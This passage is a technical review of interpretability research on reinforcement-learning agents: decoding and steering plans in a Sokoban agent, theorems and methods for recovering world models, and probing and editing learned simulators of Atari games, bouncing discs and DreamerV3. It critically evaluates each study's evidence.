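The raw-board baseline is easy to beat because a single square of the board shows only whether it holds a wall, a box or the like, while the activations at that square also include information from far away. But a probe that is given only one square can't work out a route itself, so the network must have done so. Bush and colleagues also fitted new probes to copies of the agent saved during training. The scores rose over the first 50 million steps, so the architecture alone doesn't account for them.

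### Watching a plan form

The decoded values, drawn as arrows over the board, usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. The arrows change between passes. In one handmade level, the agent's first plan sends a box down a short corridor, where it would block the only way to another box and its target. A few passes later, the arrows show a longer route that keeps the corridor open. In other levels, paths grow forward from the boxes, backward from the targets, or from several places at once. The agent still forms box routes when the researchers remove its character from the level.

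These hand-picked examples are the main evidence that the agent evaluates its plans. A measurement over 1,000 episodes supports them. The researchers held the agent still for the first five steps, which gave it 15 extra passes, and the probes' scores for its later moves rose over those passes. This improvement would not be expected if the agent only reacted to the current board.

The agent also starts to benefit from extra time to think at about the same point in training when its plans become decodable. Among the copies saved during training, those with higher probe scores solved more additional levels when given this time. This is weaker evidence than an intervention because many abilities improve together early in training.

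### Redirecting the agent

To test whether the agent uses the decoded plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent takes the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations at the squares along the short route, and the vector for the direction they wanted at the start of the long route. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the whole level by the long route. They tested 200 levels where the routes were for the agent and 200 where they were for a box, with random vectors of similar length as the control.

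| Success rate (%) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe vectors | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's path, probe vectors | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's path, random vectors | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The random vectors succeed surprisingly often, and their results vary widely. For the agent's path, the standard deviations are 33 to 38 points across only five sets of vectors. Apparently almost any disturbance along the short route can sometimes drive the agent off it. The box result in the third layer is the clearest, because random vectors hardly ever work there.

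By the standards set out earlier, the plan is decodable and causally used. It is also close to decisive, because the edits changed how whole levels played out and not just the next move. The test falls short of showing that the plan is fully decisive because the researchers repeated the "never" edit at every step. Both routes also led to a solution in these levels, so nothing strongly opposed the edit.

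### Channels that hold the route

Taufeeque and colleagues studied a different DRC agent, which received the board as an image and trained for two billion steps, compared with 250 million for the agent that Bush and colleagues studied. They inspected all 96 of its channels by eye and could read the plan without a probe. In a "box down" channel, for instance, an active square means that a box on that square will move down.

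| What the channels hold | Number |
|---|---|
| Box movements in one direction | 20 |
| Agent movements in one direction | 10 |
| Movements in several directions combined | 29 |
| The agent's next move | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label found | 21 |

The first three rows make up 59 "path channels". Some of these cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover the period from ten to fifty moves ahead. This division prevents a conflict between plans when one box must go right from a square and another must later go down from it. The agent stores the later push in a long-term channel, then transfers it to the short-term channel once the first push is over.

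The network turns the planned route into an action in stages. Kernels copy each planned box push into an agent-movement channel, shifted by one square to where the agent must stand. Four other channels pick out the move planned at the agent's current position, and another four spread that move across the whole grid, where the output layer reads it.

In an ablation test, the team erased the information that selected channels had carried over from earlier steps, so the network had to recompute them from the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Part of this gap could arise because there are more path channels, so the team repeated the test with 37 path channels chosen at random. The solve rate still fell by 41.3 per cent. The path channels therefore hold most of what the agent needs to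 remember, but the other channels hold some of it too.

The team then edited channels to make the agent take a different next move, in 10,000 situations:

| What they edited | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Next move, spread across the grid | 99.7 |
| Next move, at the agent's square | 98.9 |
| Box and agent movements | 88.1 |
| Box movements | 86.3 |
| Agent movements | 53.2 |
| Box movements, through a probe | 82.5 |
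| Agent movements, through a probe | 20.7 |

The two highest scores are weak evidence about planning, because those channels sit just before the output. It is more useful to compare the movement channels with the probes. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find a predictive representation and not a causal one, since a probe also gives weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. The scores for agent movements support this. For box movements, however, the scores differ by less than four points and their margins of error overlap, so the probe had found nearly the same thing as the channels. The agent-movement channels probably score low because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test also included moves that push one.

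### How the weights build and prune a route

The kernels between path channels are 3×3 grids of weights, small enough to interpret directly. The agent starts a plan with kernels that respond to the image and activate a few squares beside each box and target. "Plan extension kernels" then lengthen these fragments. In the "box right" channel, a forward kernel copies activation one square to the right, because a box pushed right ends up there and may be pushed right again. A backward kernel copies it one square to the left, because a box about to move right may have come from there. Weaker kernels link channels of different directions and produce turns. Each of these weights encodes where a push would put a box, so together they form part of a transition model (a rule giving the next state for each state and action), although the agent was not explicitly trained to learn one.

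Walls and other obstacles put negative values into the path channels. The same extension kernels carry these negative values along a path, weakening it back towards its last turn, where another direction can take over. The short-term channels also inhibit one another at each square, so the strongest direction suppresses the rest. Taufeeque's team calls this winner-takes-all selection.

A small level shows the parts working together. In the plan below, `#` is a wall, `.` is floor, a box stands on *a* and the target is *T*:

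```
# # # # # #
# . . # # #
# . a b c #
# . d # # #
# . e f T #
# # # # # #
```

The box can go down, down, right, right to the target, or right, right to a dead end at *c*. The real network has many channels and nonlinear gates, so this example uses a simplified rule. The value of each push is its starting value plus half the sum of the current values of the pushes just before and after it on the route. The starting value is 1 for a first push of the box or a push onto the target, −2 for a push into a wall, and 0 otherwise.

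| Push | Start | After pass 1 | After pass 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down from *a* | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Down from *d* | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Right from *e* | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Right from *f* | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Right from *a* | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Right from *b* | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Right from *c* | −2 | −2 | −2.25 |

After one pass, the fragment growing down from the box has met the one growing back from the target. On the other route, the wall beyond *c* has made the push from *b* negative, which weakens the push right from *a* in the second pass. At the box's square, down is now at 1.25 and right is at 0.75. Subtracting each from the other gives 0.5 for down and −0.5 for right, so only the downward plan survives, even though the rule never compared two complete routes.

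### Testing the mechanism

Taufeeque and colleagues tested several of these steps by disrupting them. When they removed the kernels through which "box down" and "box right" inhibit each other, two equally good routes both stayed active. In a larger level, they made the negative values at a wall positive, and the network then planned a route through the wall. They repeated this edit on cases from 512 levels where a plan had faded next to a negative square. The edit preserved the plan in 85.1 per cent of cases for long-term channels but in only 48.9 per cent for short-term ones, where inhibition between directions can also remove a plan.

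Another test examined whether the agent prefers shorter routes, since training deducted 0.1 points per step. The researchers started the network with two partly built routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing two squares. The agent took the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it took the shorter. In ordinary play, the agent chooses short routes because the network finishes connecting them sooner, and the path activations don't seem to record length.

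The team considers the agent a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach an objective, and thinks its internal objective differs slightly from the reward. The claim that the agent searches is well supported, but the claim about its objective is more doubtful, because the evidence for a difference comes from one handmade level and the path activations behave only partly like a score. They spread positive values from targets and negative values from obstacles, but they don't account for the penalty for each step. As with the cheese in the maze, the network marks where the targets are, and fixed weights turn those marks into actions that pursue the targets.

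Understanding a mechanism can also help an engineer repair it. The network was trained on 10×10 images and fails some levels on larger boards because activation fades as a route grows. In one 40×40 level, the plan never extended beyond 10 to 15 squares. Strengthening the recurrent kernels allowed the network to solve that level. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its appendix reports that 1.2 solved the level and shows the plan caught in a loop at 1.4. Either way, the factor must fall within a narrow range. Even the strengthened network fails on much larger levels.

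The main analysis covers a single trained network. In four others, trained from different random starting points, an automatic labelling method found between 28 and 36 movement and next-move channels each, along with similar extension kernels. Most of the networks also showed the winner-takes-all pattern. The automatic labels only partly matched the hand labels for box and agent channels, with an F1 score of 73.7 per cent.

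The account leaves 21 channels without a label, and the labelled channels do not match their labels exactly. Predictions from a regression on board contents and future moves correlated with the channels' activations at about 0.66 for the box channels and 0.51 for the agent channels. The account also does not explain how the agent decides to leave one box partway and work on another, or why moving the agent's starting position by one square sometimes changes the plan for no evident reason.

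### What the grid contributed

This agent was unusually easy to read because each square of the board has a matching position in every channel. After correcting for shifts of a square or two, the researchers could lay a channel over the board and inspect it. This matching also explains why a probe given one square did almost as well as one given nine. The kernels were likewise easy to read because each weight's position in a 3×3 grid corresponds to a movement on the board. Sokoban's rules also suit such a network, because a push has the same effect everywhere and affects only neighbouring squares.

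Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a non-recurrent Sokoban agent and, in preliminary probing, in a DRC that plays a small version of Pac-Man. Both networks are convolutional and both games use grids. A transformer has no built-in position for each square, and researchers had far more trouble with the language model that moved across text maps. A robot's camera sees a scene in perspective and its joints move continuously, so its plan may not resemble a path over squares. The Sokoban results show that reward alone can produce an internal planner, but they don't provide a method for finding one in a robot.

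### Must a capable agent contain a world model?

*General agents contain world models* takes a theoretical approach, proving that any agent that is good enough at enough tasks must contain a world model.

It assumes that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and probabilities that do not change over time, that the agent observes the state fully, and that every state can be reached from every other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth $n$ is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent is assumed to take the goal as an input, to always act the same way in the same circumstances, and to achieve every goal up to depth $n$ with at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable probability.

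Let $P_{ss'}(a)$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The theorem states that the agent's policy determines an estimate $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ with

$$\big|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,\big(1-P_{ss'}(a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If a push works 70 per cent of the time and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of depth 101 and 0.007 for depth 10,001. For a much rarer outcome, with a probability of one in a thousand, the bound at depth 101 is nearly five times the probability itself. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's standard and still have almost no information about rare accidents, which an overseer may care about most.

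The proof recovers each probability from the agent's choices:

1. Pick a state, an action and an outcome, say that pushing a crate on a slippery floor moves it.
2. Give the agent an either-or goal covering $n$ attempts at the push. It can aim for at most $r$ successes or for more than $r$, and its first action commits it to one of the two.
3. Repeat with $r$ rising from 0 to $n$, and note where the agent's first action changes.

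If the push works 70 per cent of the time, the chance of at most six successes in ten attempts is 35 per cent, and the chance of at most seven is 62 per cent. A perfect agent changes its choice at $r = 7$, which gives an estimate of 7/10. An imperfect agent may change somewhat early or late, and the bound allows for that. The procedure would work even on a system whose activations can't be accessed.

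The theorem does not cover short-sighted agents, whose goals all concern only the very next state. Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work, so it makes the same choice whether its two options succeed 90 and 20 per cent of the time or 60 and 50. The paper proves that such an agent's choices need not narrow down the probabilities at all.

The paper also reports an experiment in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents violated the theorem's assumption because each failed completely at some goals. The recovered model's average error still fell roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ was the goal depth that the agents handled well on average.

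The theorem's implications for minds or mechanisms are less clear. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* points out that the goals in the proof have no time limit. After its first action, an agent can satisfy them as well as possible by moving at random, so it needs knowledge only for one comparison of probabilities. A time penalty might make the result false. The extension to hidden states depends on goals that refer to those states. If goals referred only to what an agent observes, the agent could be optimal without information about the underlying world. For agents that act partly at random, the proof requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent allowed to fail more often could toss a coin at every either-or goal, and its choices would reveal nothing about what it knows.

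The theorem doesn't cover the Sokoban agents, for two reasons. First, they pursue one fixed objective and take no goal as input. Second, some states can't be reached from others, because a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out. The same is true for a robot that can knock a cup off a table. Agents can also succeed with inaccurate explicit world models, which the theorem permits if the agents' range of tasks is narrow.

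*General agents contain world models* argues that interpretability research based on interventions risks circular reasoning. Researchers edit an agent's representation of the world and expect the agent to adapt sensibly, which the paper says amounts to assuming that it has a causal model. The objection has some force against studies that take such adaptation for granted. In the Sokoban work, the adaptation was an experimental result, and the edits could have failed, as similar edits did in the language model on a grid.

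### Recovering the model from Q-values

Many model-free agents learn Q-values. $Q(s,a,g)$ is the total reward, with later rewards discounted, that the agent can expect for goal $g$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, recover a world model from these numbers. They use the equation that correct Q-values must satisfy:

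$$Q(s,a,g) = \mathbb E_{s' \sim P(s,a)}\big[r(s',g) + \gamma V(s',g)\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $V$ the value of the next state under the agent's policy, and $\gamma$ the discount factor. Ordinary Q-learning adjusts $Q$ until it fits the environment. The paper's method, P-learning, holds $Q$ fixed and adjusts a candidate model $P$ until the two sides of the equation match.

With a single goal, the answer may not be unique. In a maze where only the cheese earns a reward and $\gamma = 0.9$, a square $d$ steps away has value $0.9^d$. Two squares that are both two steps from the cheese have the same value, 0.81, so an action's Q-value is the same whichever of them it leads to. A second goal, one step from the first square and three from the other, gives them different values, 0.9 and 0.73, so the Q-values for that goal distinguish them.

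Letcher and colleagues prove how many goals suffice. If each action in a given state has only one possible outcome and there are finitely many states, one goal is enough for almost any reward function, though the maze's all-or-nothing reward can be an exception. If outcomes are uncertain, each goal gives one linear equation for the unknown probabilities, and the proof requires as many goals as there are states. Fewer goals are enough if each action can lead to only a few states. In experiments in FourRooms, a small grid world, near-perfect models took 1 goal when moves were deterministic, 4 when wind disturbed them and 20 when the agent could be teleported.

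The most striking results come from Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. The agent trained on four goals, all fingertip positions, which is far fewer than the theory for continuous spaces requires. Its Q-values were rough, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the recovered model had an error of only 0.00012. New policies trained entirely inside that model did almost as well as the best possible policies on goals the original agent had never faced, including reaching a given angular velocity.

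Across networks of different sizes, agents that earned more reward also yielded better models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error. The pattern is strong, but it comes from one environment, and larger networks may simply learn everything better. In MountainCar, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, two agents, one trained on positions and one on velocities, yielded models about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Letcher and colleagues take this to mean that agents with different aims encode similar models. But the models could also share errors because the extraction method fits a new model to each agent in the same way.

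Like the theorem, P-learning shows that the agent contains the information, but not whether the agent computes with it. In Reacher, the original agent never planned for an angular velocity, and the new policies could do so only because the researchers had built a separate model and trained them in it. The method also needs the reward function and a fully observed environment, and it works only for agents that learn Q-values. That excludes the DRC agents, which estimate how good a position is but not the value of each action in it, and robot policies trained only to copy human demonstrations.

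## Objects and motion inside learned simulators of games and simple physics

Researchers studying the Sokoban and Reacher agents first had to establish that the networks contained a model of their surroundings at all. IRIS, DIAMOND and Dreamer certainly contain one, because each includes a component trained to predict. It is less clear whether that component represents objects, such as a ball and its speed, or whether its predictions depend on those representations. A network might instead predict the next frame from local pixel patterns, without encoding the ball's position in a usable form.

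### Reading Breakout and Pong

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed IRIS and DIAMOND models trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. In Pong, two paddles bat a ball back and forth. Zhang recorded activations at every layer for 10,000 frames per game, then trained a linear probe and a small neural network on each layer to predict the true object positions, which were read from the console's memory. The table gives $R^2$ on held-out Breakout frames, using the best layer of each model.

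| Input and probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Random model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |
| IRIS, linear | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, neural network | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, neural network | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

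We can learn almost nothing about the models from the paddle and score results, because a linear probe on raw pixels does just as well. The paddle always moves along the same rows, and the score is printed on the screen.

The probes locate the ball only roughly. An $R^2$ of 0.85 for its horizontal position leaves a typical error of about 39 per cent of that position's standard deviation, since $\sqrt{1-0.85} \approx 0.39$. For the ball's height, the error is about 65 per cent of the standard deviation. Linear probes for the ball do much better in Pong, with an $R^2$ of 0.97 in IRIS and 0.98 in DIAMOND. Zhang suggests that Pong is easier because it has no bricks and fewer objects.

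The pixel baseline's score of −1.31 for the ball probably exaggerates how much the models add, because a score this far below zero is a sign of overfitting. If the pixel probe received whole colour frames, it had 12,288 inputs and only about 8,000 frames to learn from. Shuffled labels, which leave nothing to learn, also give a score of about −0.5. Zhang used the same penalty on large weights throughout, and a pixel probe with a better-chosen penalty might locate the ball too.

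The random-model score of −1.14 is also odd, because a feature as simple as the paddle's position can normally be recovered from an untrained network. Zhang doesn't explain how this control was built.

### What each layer adds

In IRIS, the horizontal position of the ball is about equally readable at every layer of the transformer, with scores between 0.84 and 0.85. The tokenizer, which compresses each frame before passing it to the transformer, already reaches 0.83. The transformer, which makes the predictions, therefore adds about 0.02, and the result mostly shows that a good image compressor preserves the ball's location.

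Zhang proposes that the tokenizer handles space and the transformer handles time. This is plausible, but the probes couldn't test it because they only targeted quantities visible in a single frame. Velocity would be a better target. The tokenizer processes each frame separately, so it can't encode how fast the ball is moving, while the transformer needs this information to predict where the ball will go. A velocity probe that failed on the tokenizer and succeeded on the transformer would be good evidence for Zhang's proposal.

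DIAMOND, whose network is a U-Net, has a different profile. A U-Net shrinks the image in stages to a small bottleneck and then expands it, with skip connections carrying detail directly from the shrinking stages to the expanding ones. In Breakout, linear scores for the ball's horizontal position are as low as −1.45 in the early stages, reach 0.78 in the last stage before the bottleneck and peak at 0.81 in the bottleneck. Overfitting may explain some of the low early scores, since those stages have far more activations.

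After the bottleneck, the linear probe fails again, scoring −0.27 at one expanding stage where the neural-network probe scores 0.91. Zhang concludes that the models represent the game approximately linearly, which fits IRIS and DIAMOND's bottleneck but not this part of DIAMOND. Someone who tried only linear probes there would wrongly conclude that the network no longer encoded the ball. The linear probe's failure also depends on the game, since in Pong it scores 0.95 at that stage.

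### Does the forecast depend on the ball?

To test whether IRIS uses the information the probes read, Zhang steered the activations at layer 5 along each probe's direction $\hat w$, with strength $\alpha$. The magnitude of $\alpha$ correlated with the change in the predicted next tokens, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, at 0.97 for the ball's horizontal position, its vertical position and the paddle. Zhang takes this as confirmation that the model uses these representations.

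A correlation this high is much weaker evidence than it seems. For small pushes in any direction, the divergence is approximately

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac12\,\alpha^2\,\hat w^\top F\,\hat w$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to the activations. The change therefore grows with the square of the push, whatever the direction means. For pushes spread evenly from zero to some maximum, the correlation between $\alpha$ and $\alpha^2$ is $\sqrt{15}/4$, or 0.97. Almost any direction that affects the output at all would give Zhang's result. Zhang reports no random-direction control for this experiment, since the random and shuffled baselines apply only to the probes.

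The size of the effect is more informative. At $\alpha = 40$, the divergence was 0.033 for the paddle and only 0.002 for the ball. Zhang infers that the model relies more on the paddle. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the same $\alpha$ could be a large shift relative to the normal variation along one direction and a small shift along another.

A convincing test would shift the ball's encoded position by a chosen amount, such as four pixels to the left, and check that the ball moves by that amount in the decoded frame while the paddle and bricks stay put. Changes of the same size along random directions, or along the direction that encodes the paddle's position, should not produce this result. The researcher could then run the model for several more frames to check whether the shifted ball bounces in the right place. The ball's position can be decoded from IRIS, but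 until someone runs such a test, it is unproven that the model uses this information to predict frames.

Zhang also replaced each of the 16 image tokens in turn with zeros, an average or a random vocabulary entry. Replacing the top-left token, which covers part of the score and bricks, produced a divergence above 1 and changed about half of the predicted tokens. The ranking of tokens was nearly the same for all three replacements, so it depended little on which one was used. This shows that the transformer depends on the top-left region of the image, but it doesn't show which objects there matter. In Breakout, a token's importance correlated with its distance from the ball at about 0.56. Read literally, this means that tokens farther from the ball tended to matter more, which gives little support to the idea that the model organises its forecast around the ball.

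### Editing a velocity and letting the model continue

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, studied a much simpler world in which two discs move in a square arena, bouncing off the walls and each other. A recurrent world model with about half a million parameters receives the discs' positions and velocities as slightly noisy numbers and encodes them in a latent state of 192 numbers. The researchers wanted to change one disc's velocity inside this state and have the model correctly predict the consequences.

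They constructed the edit in four steps:

1. Give the model 1,024 pairs of histories that are identical until a chosen moment, when one disc has a different velocity in the second history. Subtract the two latent states in each pair.
2. Use singular value decomposition to find the $r$ directions that best capture these differences, and collect them in a matrix $U_r$.
3. Fit a linear map that takes the current positions and velocities, plus the requested change, and gives the distance $c$ to move along each direction.
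4. Add the edit once, $z^* = z + U_r c$, and let the model run for 12 steps without any new observations.

The test compared the model's predicted future with what a simulator produced for the changed velocity. A case passed only if the new velocity was right, little else changed at the moment of the edit, and the trajectory stayed close to the simulator's and obeyed its physics. A model passed if at least 80 per cent of its cases passed and it met other checks, both with and without collisions.

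One or two directions were not enough. Four was the smallest number tested that worked, and Liu and Chen then fixed the method and tried it on three newly trained models:

| New model | Cases passed, no collision (%) | Cases passed, with collision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| 2 | 100.0 | 92.2 |
| 3 | 71.1 | 97.3 |

The third model missed the threshold without collisions, so two of the three passed. Random edits of the same length passed in none of the three, and edits aimed at the wrong disc or applied at the wrong time also failed to produce the requested future. By the standard set out earlier, this model causally uses velocity in its forecasts.

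The four directions also work in combination. Liu and Chen fitted the map only on changes to either the horizontal or the vertical velocity of a disc, then requested changes to both. The median pass rate was 90.1 per cent in models that had never trained on such double changes.

Compressing a change from 192 numbers to four is plausible because two discs have four velocity components between them, and one direction per component would be enough, though Liu and Chen don't assign meanings to individual directions. Their description of the network also implies that a new observation of a disc initially affects only 16 of the 192 numbers, because the rest depend on earlier steps. The difference that the edit imitates therefore starts out in a small part of the state.

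### When doing nothing also passes

Liu and Chen also tried to move a disc by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20 units in an arena about ten units wide. In all three models, rollouts met the basic accuracy criterion with the intended edit, with a random edit and with no edit, so the researchers rejected the position edit.

A position edit that had no effect could still pass the test, because a small position error usually stays about the same size until a collision. Under the limits used for velocity edits without collisions, the trajectory error could reach 0.29, and ignoring a shift of 0.20 would add only about 0.1 to it. By contrast, a velocity error keeps growing, so the largest velocity edit, 0.264 units, would produce a position difference of almost 0.8 over 12 steps of 0.25 time units each. The failed test doesn't show that the model lacks usable position information, since an experiment with larger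 shifts might succeed.

The Breakout intervention has the same problem. Almost any edit would satisfy its measure, so the measure can't show what the edit did. Liu and Chen's velocity result is more convincing because the intended edit succeeded and the controls failed.

We should expect such edits to be harder in a robot's world model, however. The tested model received velocities directly, whereas a video encoder has to extract motion from pixels. Half of the tested model's training sequences contained sudden velocity changes like those in the test, and it never had to respond to an agent's actions.

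### Where the edit goes next

In *Compact but Moving*, Chen and Liu (2026) followed the velocity edit after it entered the model. They used a Jacobian, a table in which each entry measures how much one number in the next latent state would change if one number in the current state changed slightly. Multiplying an edit by this table gives an estimate of what the edit becomes one step later. The table depends on the current state, so they recalculated it at every step.

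A toy memory with two slots illustrates the idea. Slot 1 holds whatever the network has just observed. At the next step, the network adds the contents of slot 1 to slot 2 and empties slot 1. The Jacobian and its effect on an edit to slot 1 are

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

After one step, the edit has no component left in its original direction, but the memory still holds all the information. A probe that reads slot 1 therefore works immediately after an observation and returns zero a step later. To keep reading the information, the researcher has to use the Jacobian to update the probe's direction.

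Over several steps, the sensitivities multiply. If $J_0, J_1, \dots$ are the Jacobians along the unedited rollout, the four original directions $U_4$ become, after $k$ steps,

$$U_{4,k} = J_{k-1}\cdots J_1 J_0\,U_4$$

Chen and Liu measured what share of the actual edit's squared length lay within the original four directions and what share lay within the moving ones. The ranges cover three trained models.

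| Steps after the edit | Within the original directions (%) | Within the moving directions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8–13.7 | 86.9–97.4 |
| 12 | 1.4–10.6 | 87.8–98.3 |

In some models, the original directions soon contain little more of the edit than chance would predict. Four random directions would contain about 2 per cent of an arbitrary edit on average. The network's layout is probably part of the reason. The edit starts mainly in the numbers that take in new observations, and at the next step the network passes their content to its longer-term memory, much as in the toy example. Physics also contributes, because a changed velocity soon changes the position too.

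The high figures for the moving directions measure how well a linear approximation of the network holds. They are not evidence that the model has a special four-dimensional system for velocity. The edit starts inside the four original directions, so if the network were exactly linear, the moving directions would contain the whole edit by construction.

Chen and Liu ran a stronger test of whether the approximation matters for the forecast. At a later step, they replaced the real edited state with the unedited state plus the edit predicted by the Jacobians, then let the model continue. They scored recovery as 0 if the resulting forecast was no better than with no edit and 1 if it matched the result of the original edit. Across nine trained models, each tested with and without collisions, median recovery ranged from 0.744 to 1.034, and 17 of the 18 medians were above 0.85. Two of the 18 cases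 failed stricter checks on whether the effect was specific to the intended edit.

The method also worked on an LSTM of similar size but with a 384-number state, where the moving directions contained 93.6 to 99.7 per cent of the edit and recovery was 0.894 to 0.986. Here Chen and Liu used six directions and calculated the starting edit from the state the model would have reached if it had observed the new velocity. The LSTM test therefore shows how an edit propagates, but it doesn't show that someone could construct the edit without already having that state.

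Even in this small world, linear predictions can fail for large edits. For edits a tenth as long as the original, sensitivities calculated over the next eight steps ranked the effects of 52 directions almost perfectly. For the full edit, linear predictions from the unedited state had a median error of 19 to 116 per cent of the actual change, depending on the model and the type of case. The errors were larger in cases with collisions, where a slight change in a disc's path can cause a large change after impact.

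A probe direction fitted just after an observation may fail on imagined states a few steps later, because the network may have moved or recoded the information. In the discs model, though, a single decoder reads positions and velocities from the state at every step, so a fixed nonlinear probe trained on many steps could do the same. Probes meant to read a model's forecast before an agent acts should therefore be fitted and tested on imagined states as well.

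Liu and Chen's earlier experiments are compatible with this, even though directions fitted at step 7 also worked when the researchers edited the state at steps 5, 6, 8 or 9. In each of those tests, the model had just received an observation, and the researchers inserted a new edit. The same directions can work for each new edit even though the edit shifts to different directions at later steps.

### Memory circuits in DreamerV3

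The game and disc experiments examine forecasts, not an agent's choices. Even a perfect edit to IRIS's transformer would not change the moves of an already trained policy. In Dreamer, however, a change to the recurrent memory can directly affect the agent's actions, because the actor takes that memory as input.

In *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, Sobotka (2025) looked for the parts of DreamerV3 that store memories and act on them. Sobotka used a differentiable search, which gradient descent can guide, to look for a circuit, a small subset of the network's parameters that can do the task without the others. Methods of this kind typically give each parameter a score and adjust the scores so that the network does the task with as few parameters as possible. They then keep or zero each parameter, which gives a binary mask of ones and zeros.

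Sobotka found that circuits in DreamerV3 with as little as 0.16 per cent of the original parameters retained full task performance. The model's memory representations were sparse, and the circuits emerged early in training. Applying the circuits as masks to undertrained models improved those models.

The circuit with 0.16 per cent of the parameters preserves the agent's behaviour but may no longer be able to produce its forecasts. If the count covers the complete model, many of the discarded parameters, such as those that reconstruct images or predict rewards, were not needed for acting. The figure therefore doesn't mean that the agent's whole model of the world fits into so few parameters.

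The improvement in undertrained models also has two possible explanations. The mask might remove interference from a circuit that already works, as Sobotka's account of early emergence suggests. But choosing which parameters to keep is a form of training, so the mask might also add some of the missing skill. Comparing these masks with masks of the same size, found by the same search on an unrelated task, would help distinguish the two explanations.

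Sobotka then used the circuits to edit the agent by gradient descent, changing its behaviour as intended in 90 per cent of cases on average. Unlike the Breakout and disc studies, this provides evidence that changing a circuit's parameters can change the agent's actions. However, gradient descent might do this by writing a new response into those parameters, so the result does not show that the circuit held the original memory. To test that, a researcher could store a different memory in the unedited agent, copy only the circuit's activations into another run, and check whether the agent acts on the copied memory.

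## Do successful agents model their environment accurately?

DreamerV3 kept its skill with a tiny fraction of its parameters, so an agent's success is weak evidence that its forecasts are accurate. The theorem that capable agents contain world models doesn't cover most trained agents, because it applies to agents that can pursue many goals and most pursue only one. In *Understanding the limits of latent world models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) directly tested the forecasts of three leading latent world models and concluded that none solved its tasks by modelling the environment accurately.

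Two of these models, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, learn from reward. TD-MPC2 searches a few steps ahead in latent space before it acts and uses a learned value estimate for later steps. LeWorldModel trains on recorded episodes without reward, so the researchers added a planner after training. The tasks were Pendulum (swing a pole upright with a motor), CartPole (do the same by moving the cart the pole hangs from) and Reacher (bring the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target). Each task has at most six state variables and no randomness. The researchers trained one version of each model on camera images and another on the true physical state, which includes the velocities.

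### A definition and a score

Let $T(s,a)$ be the real next state after action $a$ in state $s$, and $\mathrm{enc}(s)$ the latent state that the encoder computes from observations of $s$. A world model is faithful if

$$\mathrm{enc}(T(s,a)) = \mathrm{pred}(\mathrm{enc}(s), a)$$

and if no two states share a latent state. Taking a real step and then encoding must give the same result as encoding first and then predicting. Without the second requirement, a collapsed encoder would pass.

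Latent rollout consistency (LRC) measures how nearly a model meets the equation. The researcher encodes the start of each recorded episode $e$, runs the model forward $H$ steps with the recorded actions and no new observations, and compares the prediction $\hat z_{e,H}$ with the encoding $z_{e,H}$ of what really happened:

$$\mathrm{LRC}(H) = 1 - \frac{\sum_e \lVert z_{e,H} - \hat z_{e,H}\rVert^2}{\sum_e \lVert z_{e,H} - \bar z_H\rVert^2}$$

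Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider equivalently write the score as a variance-weighted average of $R^2$ over the latent coordinates. The scores can therefore be interpreted like a probe's $R^2$, with the average latent state $\bar z_H$ as the baseline.

Suppose a wheel turns 30° per step and the encoder stores its angle $\theta$ exactly, as $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. But the predictor has learned a speed of 36° per step. If four test episodes start at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, the average latent state is always $(0,0)$ and $\mathrm{LRC}(H) = 2\cos(6H°) - 1$.

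| Steps ahead | Predicted angle off by | Probe $R^2$ on real images | LRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6° | 1 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 30° | 1 | 0.73 |
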